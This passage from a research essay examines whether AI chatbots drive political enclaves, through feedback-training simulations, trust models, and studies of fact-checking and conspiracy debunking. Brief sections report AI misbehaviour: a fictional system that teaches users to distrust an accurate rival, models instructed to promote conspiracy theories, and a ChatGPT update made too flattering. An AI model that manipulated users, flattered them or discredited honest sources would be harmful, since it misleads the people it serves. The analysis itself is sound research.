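One model could satisfy both parties by tailoring its answers to each user's party. In an exploratory experiment, the researchers gave each model balanced feedback but stated the user's party in every training example. Afterwards, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. When each copy of a model had its own audience, Mistral's copies had diverged least and Qwen's most, which suggests that personalization might sometimes replace divergence between systems. This evidence is weak because each model had only one training run. Tailoring would also bring back the problem of one system telling different users different things, though the Princeton audit found only a small effect of this kind in ChatGPT.

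### Pooling the feedback

Törnberg and colleagues found that mixing the audiences' feedback before training removed most of the divergence between two copies of a small version of Qwen (0.5 billion parameters). When each copy was trained on a separate audience's feedback, the two disagreed on 31.9% of new questions. Replacing a quarter of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced disagreement to 21.3%. Replacing half reduced it to 16.9%, three quarters to 10.0%, and all of it to 3.8%.

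The same small model diverged more when it received more feedback from the same kind of audience. Disagreement rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. But the researchers ran each condition only once. The run with 20 users and the run with no pooling seem to have differed only in their random seed, yet disagreement was 26.9% in the first and 31.9% in the second. Chance could therefore explain a difference of a few points between neighbouring conditions, but the fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much too large to dismiss as chance.

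### Simulating the spiral

To see what happens when choice and training influence each other repeatedly, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four AI models. Each user has a fixed political position *x* between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and half the users belong to a group centred at −0.4 and half to one centred at 0.4. The models start close to the centre with small random differences. In each of 100 rounds, every user chooses a model, and a model at position *z* has the appeal

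*U* = −*α*|*x* − *z*| + *ρ*,

where *α* is how much users care about political distance and *ρ* is a bonus that applies only to the model they chose last time. The probability of choosing a model is proportional to *e*<sup>*U*</sup>. The model then moves to

*z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*,

where *f* is the average feedback from its audience, *η* is how strongly it responds to feedback, and *λ* is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the centre. In the main simulation, *α* is 4, *η* is 0.05, *λ* is 0.01 and *ρ* is zero.

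With these values, the models moved apart and attracted increasingly different audiences. A model that started slightly to the left or right of another usually stayed on that side, and starting and final positions correlated at 0.974. A small initial difference could therefore determine which model later served which party, although no company had planned it. The divergence largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models or gave every model the same pooled feedback.

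A simpler case shows why the result depends so much on *α*. Suppose there are two models, at 0.1 and −0.1, and every user is at exactly 0.4 or −0.4. With *α* at 4, a right-leaning user chooses the model on the right 69% of the time. That model's audience then has an average position of 0.15, so the feedback draws the model further to the right. With *α* at 2, the user chooses it only 60% of the time, its audience averages 0.08, and the model moves back towards the centre. In this simplified version, small differences grow only if *α* is greater than

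(*η* + *λ*) / (0.4*η*),

which is 3 for the main simulation's values. Raising *λ* to 0.05 raises the threshold to 5, which fits the researchers' finding that a stronger pull to the centre suppresses the spiral. Gentler training raises it too. The researchers estimate *η* at about 0.018 for their milder training method, and the threshold would then be about 3.9.

Nobody knows the real value of *α*, which represents how much people care about political differences between models. The companion experiment measured the gap *g* between the parties' choices, but the same gap could mean that people care a great deal about small differences or only a little about large ones. The researchers therefore had to assume values for *d*, half the difference in political distance that a user perceives between two models, to calculate *α* = atanh(*g*)/*d*.

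| Choice gap in the companion experiment | *α* if *d* = 0.10 | *α* if *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points (initial task) | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points (later task, paid for accuracy) | 2.02 | 4.03 |

Only one of the four values is above 3, and it is close to the value used in the main simulation. The researchers found that a habit of returning to the same model could push borderline cases into divergence, and 71% of participants did return. They don't claim that AI systems will inevitably split, and their results include plausible cases with and without divergence.

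### From the simulation to the market

The training experiments used audiences split 90% to 10% by party, which is much stronger sorting than the companion experiment found. With its 19.9-point gap between the parties' choices, two equally popular systems would each draw about 60% of their audience from one party and 40% from the other. The pooling experiment gives a rough idea of the effect of such audiences. Replacing three quarters of the feedback with pooled feedback reduced the partisan difference between the two feedback streams to about that of 60/40 audiences, and the copies then disagreed on 10.0% of questions. With fully pooled feedback, they still disagreed on 3.8%.

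The simulated feedback was also more partisan than real people's feedback would be. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer a certain answer. In an audience that is 90% Democratic, about 66% of real people would prefer it, but 90% of the simulated users would, because every simulated user follows their party's majority. Real users also give feedback on recipes, emails and computer code, which would dilute any political signal.

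The paired copies also diverged less when the training was milder, disagreeing on only 3.1% of new questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Commercial training differs from both versions, but outsiders can't easily check how, because companies disclose little about their use of feedback. Larger models might respond more or less strongly. These experiments show no clear trend with size, since the 20-billion-parameter model diverged less than the smallest of the three but more than the middle one.

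User feedback can change a commercial product. Free Systems recounts how OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said it would rely less on short-term feedback. That case involved flattery rather than partisanship, and it shows that a developer can notice an unwanted change and reverse it within days. A slow political drift might be harder to spot. Developers could look for one by asking the same political questions after each update, or by testing how a model would change if its users had a different mix of political views.

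ChatGPT, the largest product, already gets roughly equal amounts of feedback from both parties, so the spiral would push it little in either direction. A small product whose users mostly favor one party is more likely to drift, but it would affect few people. Törnberg's simulation leaves out this difference in size, because its four models start out almost equally attractive to everyone.

It also leaves out price, quality and defaults. A person may use Copilot because their employer pays for it, or Meta AI because it is built into an app they already have. Quality could lead supporters of both parties to choose the same products. In ISD's audit of answers about American elections, 89% of responses from GPT-5.5 and 84% from Gemini were accurate, specific and complete, compared with 66% from Grok and 64% from Claude's Sonnet model. Voters of either party who wanted reliable answers to such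 questions would have reason to choose one of the two most popular products. If the leading products become equally good and cheap, however, politics could decide more people's choices than it does now.

The third condition has the least evidence. No experiment has shown that people choose systems along political lines in response to the differences that partisan feedback creates. Törnberg and colleagues propose asking people to choose between their Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without knowing which is which. Evidence from existing products doesn't clearly show a spiral either. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they hadn't changed much in response to the political shift in Washington. Grok's changes are weak evidence for the spiral, since its owner has had other ways to influence its answers.

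Pooling user feedback would be harder between companies than within one. A company can balance the feedback from its own users, but if most of them support one party, it may have few users who oppose that party. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common tests and independent audits, none of which would require companies to exchange users' private conversations. Companies may resist because they want to keep their data to themselves and please their existing customers. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences a shared standard should reflect and how much weight to give minorities.

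Some companies may want to serve one political side. Brookings found that newer chatbots on conservative social networks are already dividing the market, though their performance is uneven. In a Stanford GSB article, Hall considers the idea of building separate models for different political views. He says this would give people a choice and keep any one company from imposing its values on everyone, but a model that people pick because it shares their values might tell them only what they already believe. Pooled feedback would do little to prevent this, because the slant would come from the company's instructions and choice of training data.

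## Why people might distrust everything outside their own group

The fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues suggests that people can choose different AI systems and still believe what outsiders tell them. The retreat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe therefore needs an additional cause, which they suggest is fear of being deceived.

### Missing voices and discredited voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes two kinds of closed group. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics. They might be reliable about opera and contemporary art, but he could miss his country's slide into fascism. In an echo chamber, members may hear outside voices but have learned to regard them as unreliable, malicious or dishonest.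 They trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and to belong they must accept core beliefs that include the reasons for distrusting everyone else.

An ideological enclave is an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. Its members may also be in a bubble, but they need not be.

Exposure to other views can burst a bubble, because the people in it have no particular reason to dismiss what they have been missing. The same exposure may have no effect on an echo chamber, or may even strengthen it. Nguyen's example is a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts control the minds of all outsiders, and that outsiders will deny this. When a follower meets someone who denies it, the leader's prediction comes true, which gives the follower a reason to trust the leader more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this kind of advance warning evidential preemption.

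The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory claimed that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child trafficking ring. Edgar Welch, who believed the theory, entered the restaurant with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Members of the online forum where the theory had spread concluded that Welch was a paid actor.

The members of an echo chamber may be reasoning carefully. Hardly anyone has personally checked the evidence for climate change. Most people who accept it trust journalists, who trust scientific institutions, whose members trust specialists in other fields. The specialists' evidence will not persuade someone who distrusts the journalists reporting it. Distrusting nearly everyone is also sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to do so.

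AI systems could contribute to both bubbles and echo chambers. A system that leaves out one side's arguments puts its users in a bubble, though they might get out of it by talking to another system. A system that teaches its users that rival systems lie is helping to build an echo chamber. Nguyen thinks that bubbles easily form by accident, but that most echo chambers are probably set up or maintained on purpose because they are useful for gaining power. If he is right, the unplanned effects of search, memory and feedback training are more likely to produce bubbles than echo chambers.

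### Scenarios of retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), an essay he labels as speculation, describes one way enclaves could grow stronger. He expects ideological movements to use AI to win converts and to keep rivals from converting their own members. A movement could use its members' chat logs and emails to learn which messages keep them loyal. Large movements would have more money and data for this than small ones, so he expects the world to end up with fewer, more powerful ideologies. These might also have fewer internal splits, because the same tools would standardize what members believe. He thinks the change will probably be gradual and that defences will improve too.

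One reader replied that there might be as many ideologies as before, but each would be "stickier", or harder to leave. Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number. Stickiness matters more than the number for the 2023 argument, since two groups that never listen to each other are enough to destroy consensus reality.

Kokotajlo also quotes an online commenter's suggestion that taking arguments at face value might already be a "security vulnerability". People without a trusted filter would then ignore the argument and use signs of group membership that are hard to fake to judge whether the speaker seems to be a friend. This could be sensible, because a convincing argument is weaker evidence when false claims have them almost as often as true ones. If someone can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, hearing one should raise a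 listener's belief in a claim from 50% to 80%. If AI systems made convincing arguments available for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, hearing one should raise that belief only to 51%.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argues that many people want to preserve their ideology and pass it on, and that persuasive AI would make this easier. It would also give them a reason to keep themselves and their children away from content that doesn't match their views, for fear that a rival AI would manipulate them. In her pessimistic scenario, conservative parents reject AI tutors made by large technology companies and buy tutors that share their values from another company. Worry about disinformation makes people eager for technology that locks in what they already believe. At the extreme, people need protective filters to stay sane, and ideological groups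 become almost completely isolated.

In her milder central scenario, people in democratic countries are more polarized and segregated after ten years, but only a small percentage hold very strange beliefs. As evidence that parents would want some control, Barnes cites surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. These surveys don't show that parents would buy a partisan tutor, though.

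Barnes also argues that an AI system can have a lasting influence without permanently changing someone's mind in one conversation. It only has to become the source they trust most and bring them back before the effect wears off. People could therefore develop a long-term dependence on a system they keep returning to, even if each conversation's effect is as short-lived as those in the persuasion experiments.

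Ozzie Gooen's 2025 scenario, which he presents as speculative fiction, gives each worldview its own reasoning system. In 2028, supporters of Donald Trump's movement use DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and DR-MAGA has become very good at making its users distrust the accurate one. The systems then compete for uncommitted people, because committed users are much more expensive to convert. Eventually most people are locked in to one system. This scenario is the closest to the 2023 passage because the AI system itself discredits a rival source.

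In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that if AI systems could argue for any view better than people can, people might become more stubborn about arguments in general. This could protect them from falsehoods, but it could also lead them to ignore important discoveries and good advice from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* likewise suggests that awareness of AI persuasion could reduce trust in all information. Clarke and Whittlestone worry most about this happening to sources that people of different parties trust, and think that too little trust in public health advice was probably behind the refusal of vaccines and masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

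Stubbornness of this kind would not in itself create enclaves, because an enclave requires people to keep trusting insiders while losing trust in outsiders. Changes in trust could therefore distinguish the scenarios. If Barnes or Gooen is right, people's trust in the other side's sources should fall much further than their trust in their own side's. If people simply become stubborn, their trust in both should fall, and they should also become harder for their own side to persuade.

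### One denial and two listeners

Distrust of outsiders can grow even when everyone reasons correctly. For example, a listener might be 90% sure that a new factory is safe. She hears from an outside source that she thinks is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable source gives the correct answer 90% of the time, while an unreliable one always says the factory is unsafe, perhaps because the source's owner wants it closed. This source says the factory is unsafe.

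Out of 1,000 such situations, the claim would be true in 900 and false in 100, and half of the sources in each set would be reliable.

- Where the claim is true, 450 sources are reliable, and 45 of them wrongly deny it.
- Where the claim is false, 50 sources are reliable, and 45 of them correctly deny it.
- All 500 unreliable sources deny it, 450 of them wrongly.

That makes 590 denials. The claim is true in 495 of these cases, so the listener should still be about 84% sure of it. The source is reliable in only 90 of them, so her trust in it should fall from 50% to about 15%. The denial should therefore lower her trust in the source much more than her confidence in the claim about the factory.

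A second listener began only 10% sure that the factory was safe. The same calculation gives 910 denials, of which 410 come from reliable sources. His trust falls only to about 45%, and his belief that the factory was safe drops to 6%. The two listeners began with equal trust in the source, heard the same words and followed the same rules, but their trust in it now differs by 30 percentage points.

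A second denial changes the first listener's mind even less. If the source denies an unrelated claim that she is also 90% sure of, her belief in that claim falls only to 89%, and her trust in the source drops from 15% to 3%. If the second listener was again only 10% sure of the new claim, his trust in the source is still 40%.

There is a short formula behind these figures. If *b* is the listener's belief in the claim, a denial multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by

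0.9(1 − *b*) + 0.1*b*,

which is the chance that a reliable source would deny it. This is 0.18 for the first listener and 0.82 for the second. The first listener's even odds become 0.18 to 1, or 15%.

### What the result depends on

The first listener loses trust quickly because she starts out so confident. If she had been 50% sure, her trust would have fallen only to 33%. Her trust also stays low because she can't check the claim. If an inspection later proved the factory unsafe, her trust would rise to 47%. It would not recover fully, because an unreliable source is slightly more likely than a reliable one to make a correct denial. In this example, a single statement in favour of the factory would prove the source reliable. An unreliable source would be harder to recognize if it sometimes told the truth against its interest.

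Her assumption about what an unreliable source does matters just as much. The table shows the effect of one denial under three such assumptions, with all other numbers unchanged.

| An unreliable source ... | Listener who began at 90%: belief | Trust | Listener who began at 10%: belief | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always denies the claim | 84% | 15% | 6% | 45% |
| answers at random | 79% | 26% | 5% | 62% |
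| always says the opposite of the truth | 92% | 17% | 12% | 89% |

If unreliable sources answer at random, the second listener comes to trust the source more because it told him what he expected to hear. If unreliable sources always say the opposite of the truth, the denial makes the first listener slightly surer of her claim, and the same source's next denial can then drive the two listeners further apart. For example, if she is 90% sure of another claim and he is 10% sure, the source's denial would raise her confidence in it to 98% and lower his to 3%.

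This would be less serious if people consulted many sources and judged each separately. Suppose ten outside sources deny the first claim. If the listener gives each its own 50% chance of being reliable, and reliable sources err independently, her confidence in the claim falls from 90% to 4%, while her trust in each source falls only from 50% to 46%.

But she may believe that all ten sources answer to the same people, so that either all of them are reliable or none are. Her belief after ten denials is then 87%, higher than after one denial. Her trust falls to 3%, because reliable sources would probably not have been so unanimous. Nguyen observes that conspiracy theories often treat independent witnesses as if they were one. A listener could apply the same reasoning to AI systems if she thought that every developer trained its system to favour the same politics. The close agreement among many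 systems would give her some reason to think so.

The calculation could represent greater awareness of AI fakery as lower starting trust. If the first listener gave the source only a 20% chance of being reliable, a denial would lower her belief to 88% instead of 84%, leaving her further from the truth when the source is right. But an enclave would form only if she kept a higher starting trust for her own side.

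### Published models of trust

The example is similar to models that philosophers have used for years. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two of them. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable source in effect flips a coin, as in the second row of the table. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model also allows for sources that tend to say the opposite of the truth. In simulations, groups of people who reasoned as in the second model typically split into opposing camps.

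Collins and colleagues tested whether people judge sources by what they say. Participants read claims that were either expected, such as that drinking plenty is good for a severe cough, or unexpected, such as that valium is one of the best remedies. Each claim came from a more reliable source, such as a clinical nurse specialist, or a less reliable one, such as a drug addict. Participants lowered their opinion of sources that made unexpected claims, and gave less weight to claims from sources they considered unreliable. This supports the basic mechanism, although claims about cough remedies are much less emotionally charged than political disputes.

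*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how small biases can produce large differences in trust. People in its model never learn the truth for certain, so they judge sources by how well the sources agree with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume has no political bias. Distrust can then grow even if no source tries to discredit another.

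A small bias can make a worthless source look more accurate than an honest one. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's judgments have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. A perfectly accurate source will then agree with her judgments at a correlation of only 0.1, and an honest source whose accuracy is 0.4 will agree at 0.04. Suppose her judgments also have a correlation of 0.05 with her party's line, which is unrelated to the truth. A source that merely repeats that line will agree with her at 0.05. If she believes she is unbiased, she will divide each source's agreement with her by 0.1 to estimate its accuracy, which gives 0.5 for the partisan source and 0.4 for the honest one.

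Reading more widely doesn't necessarily help someone who misjudges whatever she reads. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement can be about as large when people see a diverse range of sources as when they see only sources on their own side. Adding more sources may even increase it. But disagreement is generally small if everyone sees the same unbiased source, even when the people themselves are biased, because they have no biased alternatives to prefer.

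*Learning News Bias: Misspecifications and Consequences* presents another model, in which people judge unfamiliar sources by comparing them with news outlets they know. If they misjudge the bias of the familiar outlets, they will misjudge the new sources too. People could judge a new AI system in the same way, by comparing its answers with their usual news. Regular viewers of two opposing channels might then reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot, even if it had told neither of them anything false.

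These models and the simulated factions described in the first section show that mistrust can divide people who are neither stupid nor malicious, but not how often this happens. Each model also assumes that people have no agreed way to find out who was right. In daily life, though, people can check whether a shop was open or a recipe worked, and they may keep some trust in a source that has passed many such tests, even when it tells them something unwelcome about politics.

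### What social media studies can tell us

Researchers have studied enclaves on social media for much longer than they have studied AI systems. Most people's reading is less one-sided than popular accounts of echo chambers suggest. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) ran an experiment on a news platform that recorded which articles readers opened. Even when the platform showed where articles came from, 36% of those the average partisan opened were from politically sympathetic sources, 33% from neutral sources and 31% from opposing ones.

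Facebook is more lopsided. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what American adults saw there in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But only about 7% of what the median user saw was political, and a similar share was news.

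Nyhan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 23,377 users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, Facebook reduced the share of content from like-minded sources to 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including hostility between parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

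The result that Nyhan and colleagues found is good evidence that a moderate reduction in like-minded content doesn't quickly reduce polarization, but it is much weaker evidence about enclaves. If Nguyen is right, seeing other views would have little effect on users in an echo chamber, and users outside one had no echo chamber to undo, so the result would be the same in either case. The treatment also replaced like-minded content mostly with content from sources that leaned neither way, so participants saw only a little more from the other side. They also engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts they did see.

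More generally, Nguyen objects to several studies that concluded worries about echo chambers are exaggerated because liberals and conservatives visit many of the same websites. That overlap is evidence against bubbles, but a conservative who reads the New York Times every day to find out what the enemy is saying could still be deep in an echo chamber.

Americans were divided over which news sources to trust before chatbots became a concern. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 75% of conservative Republicans said they trusted news from Fox News, while 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) cites research going back to 2012 and notes that traditional news organizations have also been losing the public's trust. If AI systems drive people into enclaves, they will add to this distrust, and researchers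 would have to separate what AI caused from what already existed.

### Vigilance and warnings

Barnes herself gives a reason to doubt that people will need to hide from AI persuasion. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to control someone. She notes that MKUltra, a secret American programme to develop mind control, had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* for the related observation that people often keep their ethical and political beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them.

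The persuasion experiments count against a strong version of this view, at least in the short term. The argument from evolution is also about strangers, whereas Barnes expects people to spend much more time with AI companions and assistants than with any campaigner, and people may be less suspicious of a companion they trust. The vigilance that protects people from a skilled liar can also keep them from accepting a correction. Someone who withdraws out of fear of AI ends up in much the same position whether or not the fear was justified.

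Participants in the election study by Lin and colleagues could still be persuaded when they knew the chatbot would try to change their minds. In another experiment described earlier, ChatGPT was less persuasive about economics when it seemed to have a partisan bias, and people who discounted it for this reason were probably rejecting accurate information. These results suggest that people may object more to a system that seems to side with the other party than to one set up to persuade them. That would support the scenarios with enclaves over general stubbornness, but the comparison is loose because the studies differed in subject and design.

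The studies discussed here provide no direct evidence that AI systems have driven anyone into an enclave. The data from Facebook and from Gallup's news platform predate ChatGPT. The two chatbot experiments measured how much people responded to one system, but not whether wariness of it made them distrust human outsiders or return to their own side. Researchers could test this by warning a randomly chosen half of their participants about AI-written propaganda, then asking everyone how much they trusted a set of true reports, some from outlets on their own side and some from outlets on the other. If the warning lowered trust in both equally, it would have made people more cynical, but only a larger fall for the other side's outlets would be a step towards enclaves. The researchers would have to test the participants again months later to see whether that larger fall had lasted.

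## Whether AI systems can be a source that opponents share

The opposite prediction is that AI systems will give opponents a shared source, because few organizations can build a leading one. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* contrasts AI with social media, which let almost anyone publish at little cost. Only the largest companies and states can train the most capable models, and one product, ChatGPT, has roughly 900 million weekly users. The leading developers hire from the same few thousand researchers and train their models on overlapping collections of text, in which newspapers and academic publishers have a far larger share than they do on the internet as a whole. Developers then train the models to follow mainstream expert opinion, so even the models' mistakes tend to be conventional.

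In its strongest form, the prediction is that opponents will get the same facts without having to trust each other. Developers compete on accuracy, so a system that is wrong about checkable facts should lose users. Someone who would never open the other side's newspaper can privately question the same system their opponents use and ask for as much evidence as they want. Unlike a newspaper, the system can respond to that person's own reasons for doubt. People would keep their different values but argue about them from a common set of facts. In the toy model of the first section, the gap between two groups that receive the same answer always shrinks by the fraction *w*.

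The Argument cites the printing press as a precedent. Protestants used it against the Pope, but printing also spread a standard form of English and made uniform laws and tax records practical. The essay concedes that a shared picture of reality need not be true, and that people can ask a handful of systems for the best case for any position. It also doubts that owners can easily make a model's answers depart from the text it learned from. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company had to reverse many of the changes. Systems can still give very different answers to some questions, as Grok and GPT did when Convovo asked them to pick candidates.

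### Checking claims in public

On X, people already ask AI systems to settle factual disputes in front of their opponents. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. As noted earlier, *@Grok Is This True?* found that the two systems agreed on 52.6% of posts and contradicted each other outright on 13.6%. If at least one system rated each of the remaining posts unclear, the two agreed on at most 79% of the posts that both called either true or false.

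A newer comparison, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), found a similar level of agreement on clear verdicts. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had a Perplexity model judge the posts in a sample of 600. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, counting only the posts it could resolve. It could also resolve 167 of the claims that Grok had given a mixed verdict, and it rated 100 of them accurate. People who consult different systems will therefore often get the same answer, but less often when the claim is partly true or the evidence is unclear.

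In Renault's sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7%. Wack and Warren cite later figures from the same researchers, based on 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3%.

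Partisans respond to these corrections, but their response can depend on which system is named as the source. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Both systems rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than other posts, as professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters have done in earlier research. A source that corrects one side more often may lose that side's trust even if every correction is right.

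AI fact-checks can also reassure people who doubt something true. In Wack and Warren's study, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. X's crowdsourced system, Community Notes, lets volunteers write notes confirming that a post is accurate but never displays those notes. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about carried a displayed note of any kind. However, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, so most gave readers little to check. The answers also often reach only small audiences, according to Wack and Warren's account of Bobek and colleagues' *Asking Grok* (2026), which analysed 169,137 exchanges, so many of them do little to build consensus reality.

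### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often have a ready explanation for why official sources would lie. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

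In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, attached an expression of concern to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained extra rows from a coding error and that the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them. The researchers say their corrected results have the same direction and substantive size, but *Science* was still evaluating them. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own.

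The original team repeated the experiment with 2,193 new participants in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) to find out why it works. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model condensed this into a statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The first of two studies varied one feature of the conversation at a time.

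| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard one, but the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. In the second study, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The researchers suggest that people could do nearly as well as the AI if they had the same evidence.

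These results count against the strongest version of the enclave argument, in which members dismiss whatever an outsider tells them. The conversations reduced belief by 10.7 points even among people with relatively low trust in AI. Among participants whose friends and family mostly shared the theory, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. The estimated effect was 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, only about a quarter of those who started out leaning towards belief ended up leaning against it, and people deep in an echo chamber may never sign up for a paid online study.

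In the toy model, the second study implies a *w* of about 0.16 if the system answers that the theory is certainly false. Suppose a believer starts at 80 and a sceptic at 20, and both have such a conversation. If the sceptic moves by the same fraction as the believer, they end at about 67 and 17, and the gap between them falls from 60 points to about 50.

AI systems can also promote conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that leading models told to mislead people increased belief in these theories about as much, on average, as debunking reduced it. Further conversation could reverse the increase. When the models followed their instructions, debunking moved what participants were willing to post away from conspiracy theories roughly three times as far as promotion moved it towards them. Debunking might therefore have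 an advantage in public discussion even if it has none in private conversation.

Shared facts are scarcest just after a shocking event. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to a conversation with a debunking chatbot, a fact sheet with citations, or an unrelated chat. They concluded that the chatbot could counter such theories while they were still emerging. The researchers had told the chatbot to admit when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion, which an everyday chatbot may not do.

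### Statements that a divided group can endorse

An AI system can't settle a disagreement about values by supplying evidence, but it may be able to write a statement that people on both sides accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write such statements for small groups in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted 16 statements, a second model predicted how much each member would agree with each one, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

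Choosing the draft with the highest average predicted rating is only one possible rule. If the predicted ratings of one draft are 6, 6, 6 and 2 on a seven-point scale, its average is 5. Another draft with a predicted rating of 4.5 from everyone has a lower average, but its lowest rating is higher. A rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which maximizes the lowest rating, would choose the second draft. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in people's actual agreement between the rules they tried.

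Participants preferred the model's statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left someone's opinion out, that person was more likely to reject the result, so the statements were not platitudes that would suit any group. A statement that people agree on can still favor one side. In an example about speed limits, two of three people wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement described the current limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving too fast.

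### Neutrality as approval by both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, extend this idea to everyday answers. They define a neutral answer to a question about values as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the average approval of an answer on each side. The researchers first discard any answer that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the one with the smallest value of

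|*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>|.

The test of the definition used 20 American policy issues and ten questions on each from Reddit, some neutral and some angry or one-sided. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven questions, for a total of 208,152 evaluations in the dataset. Approval runs from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

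| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

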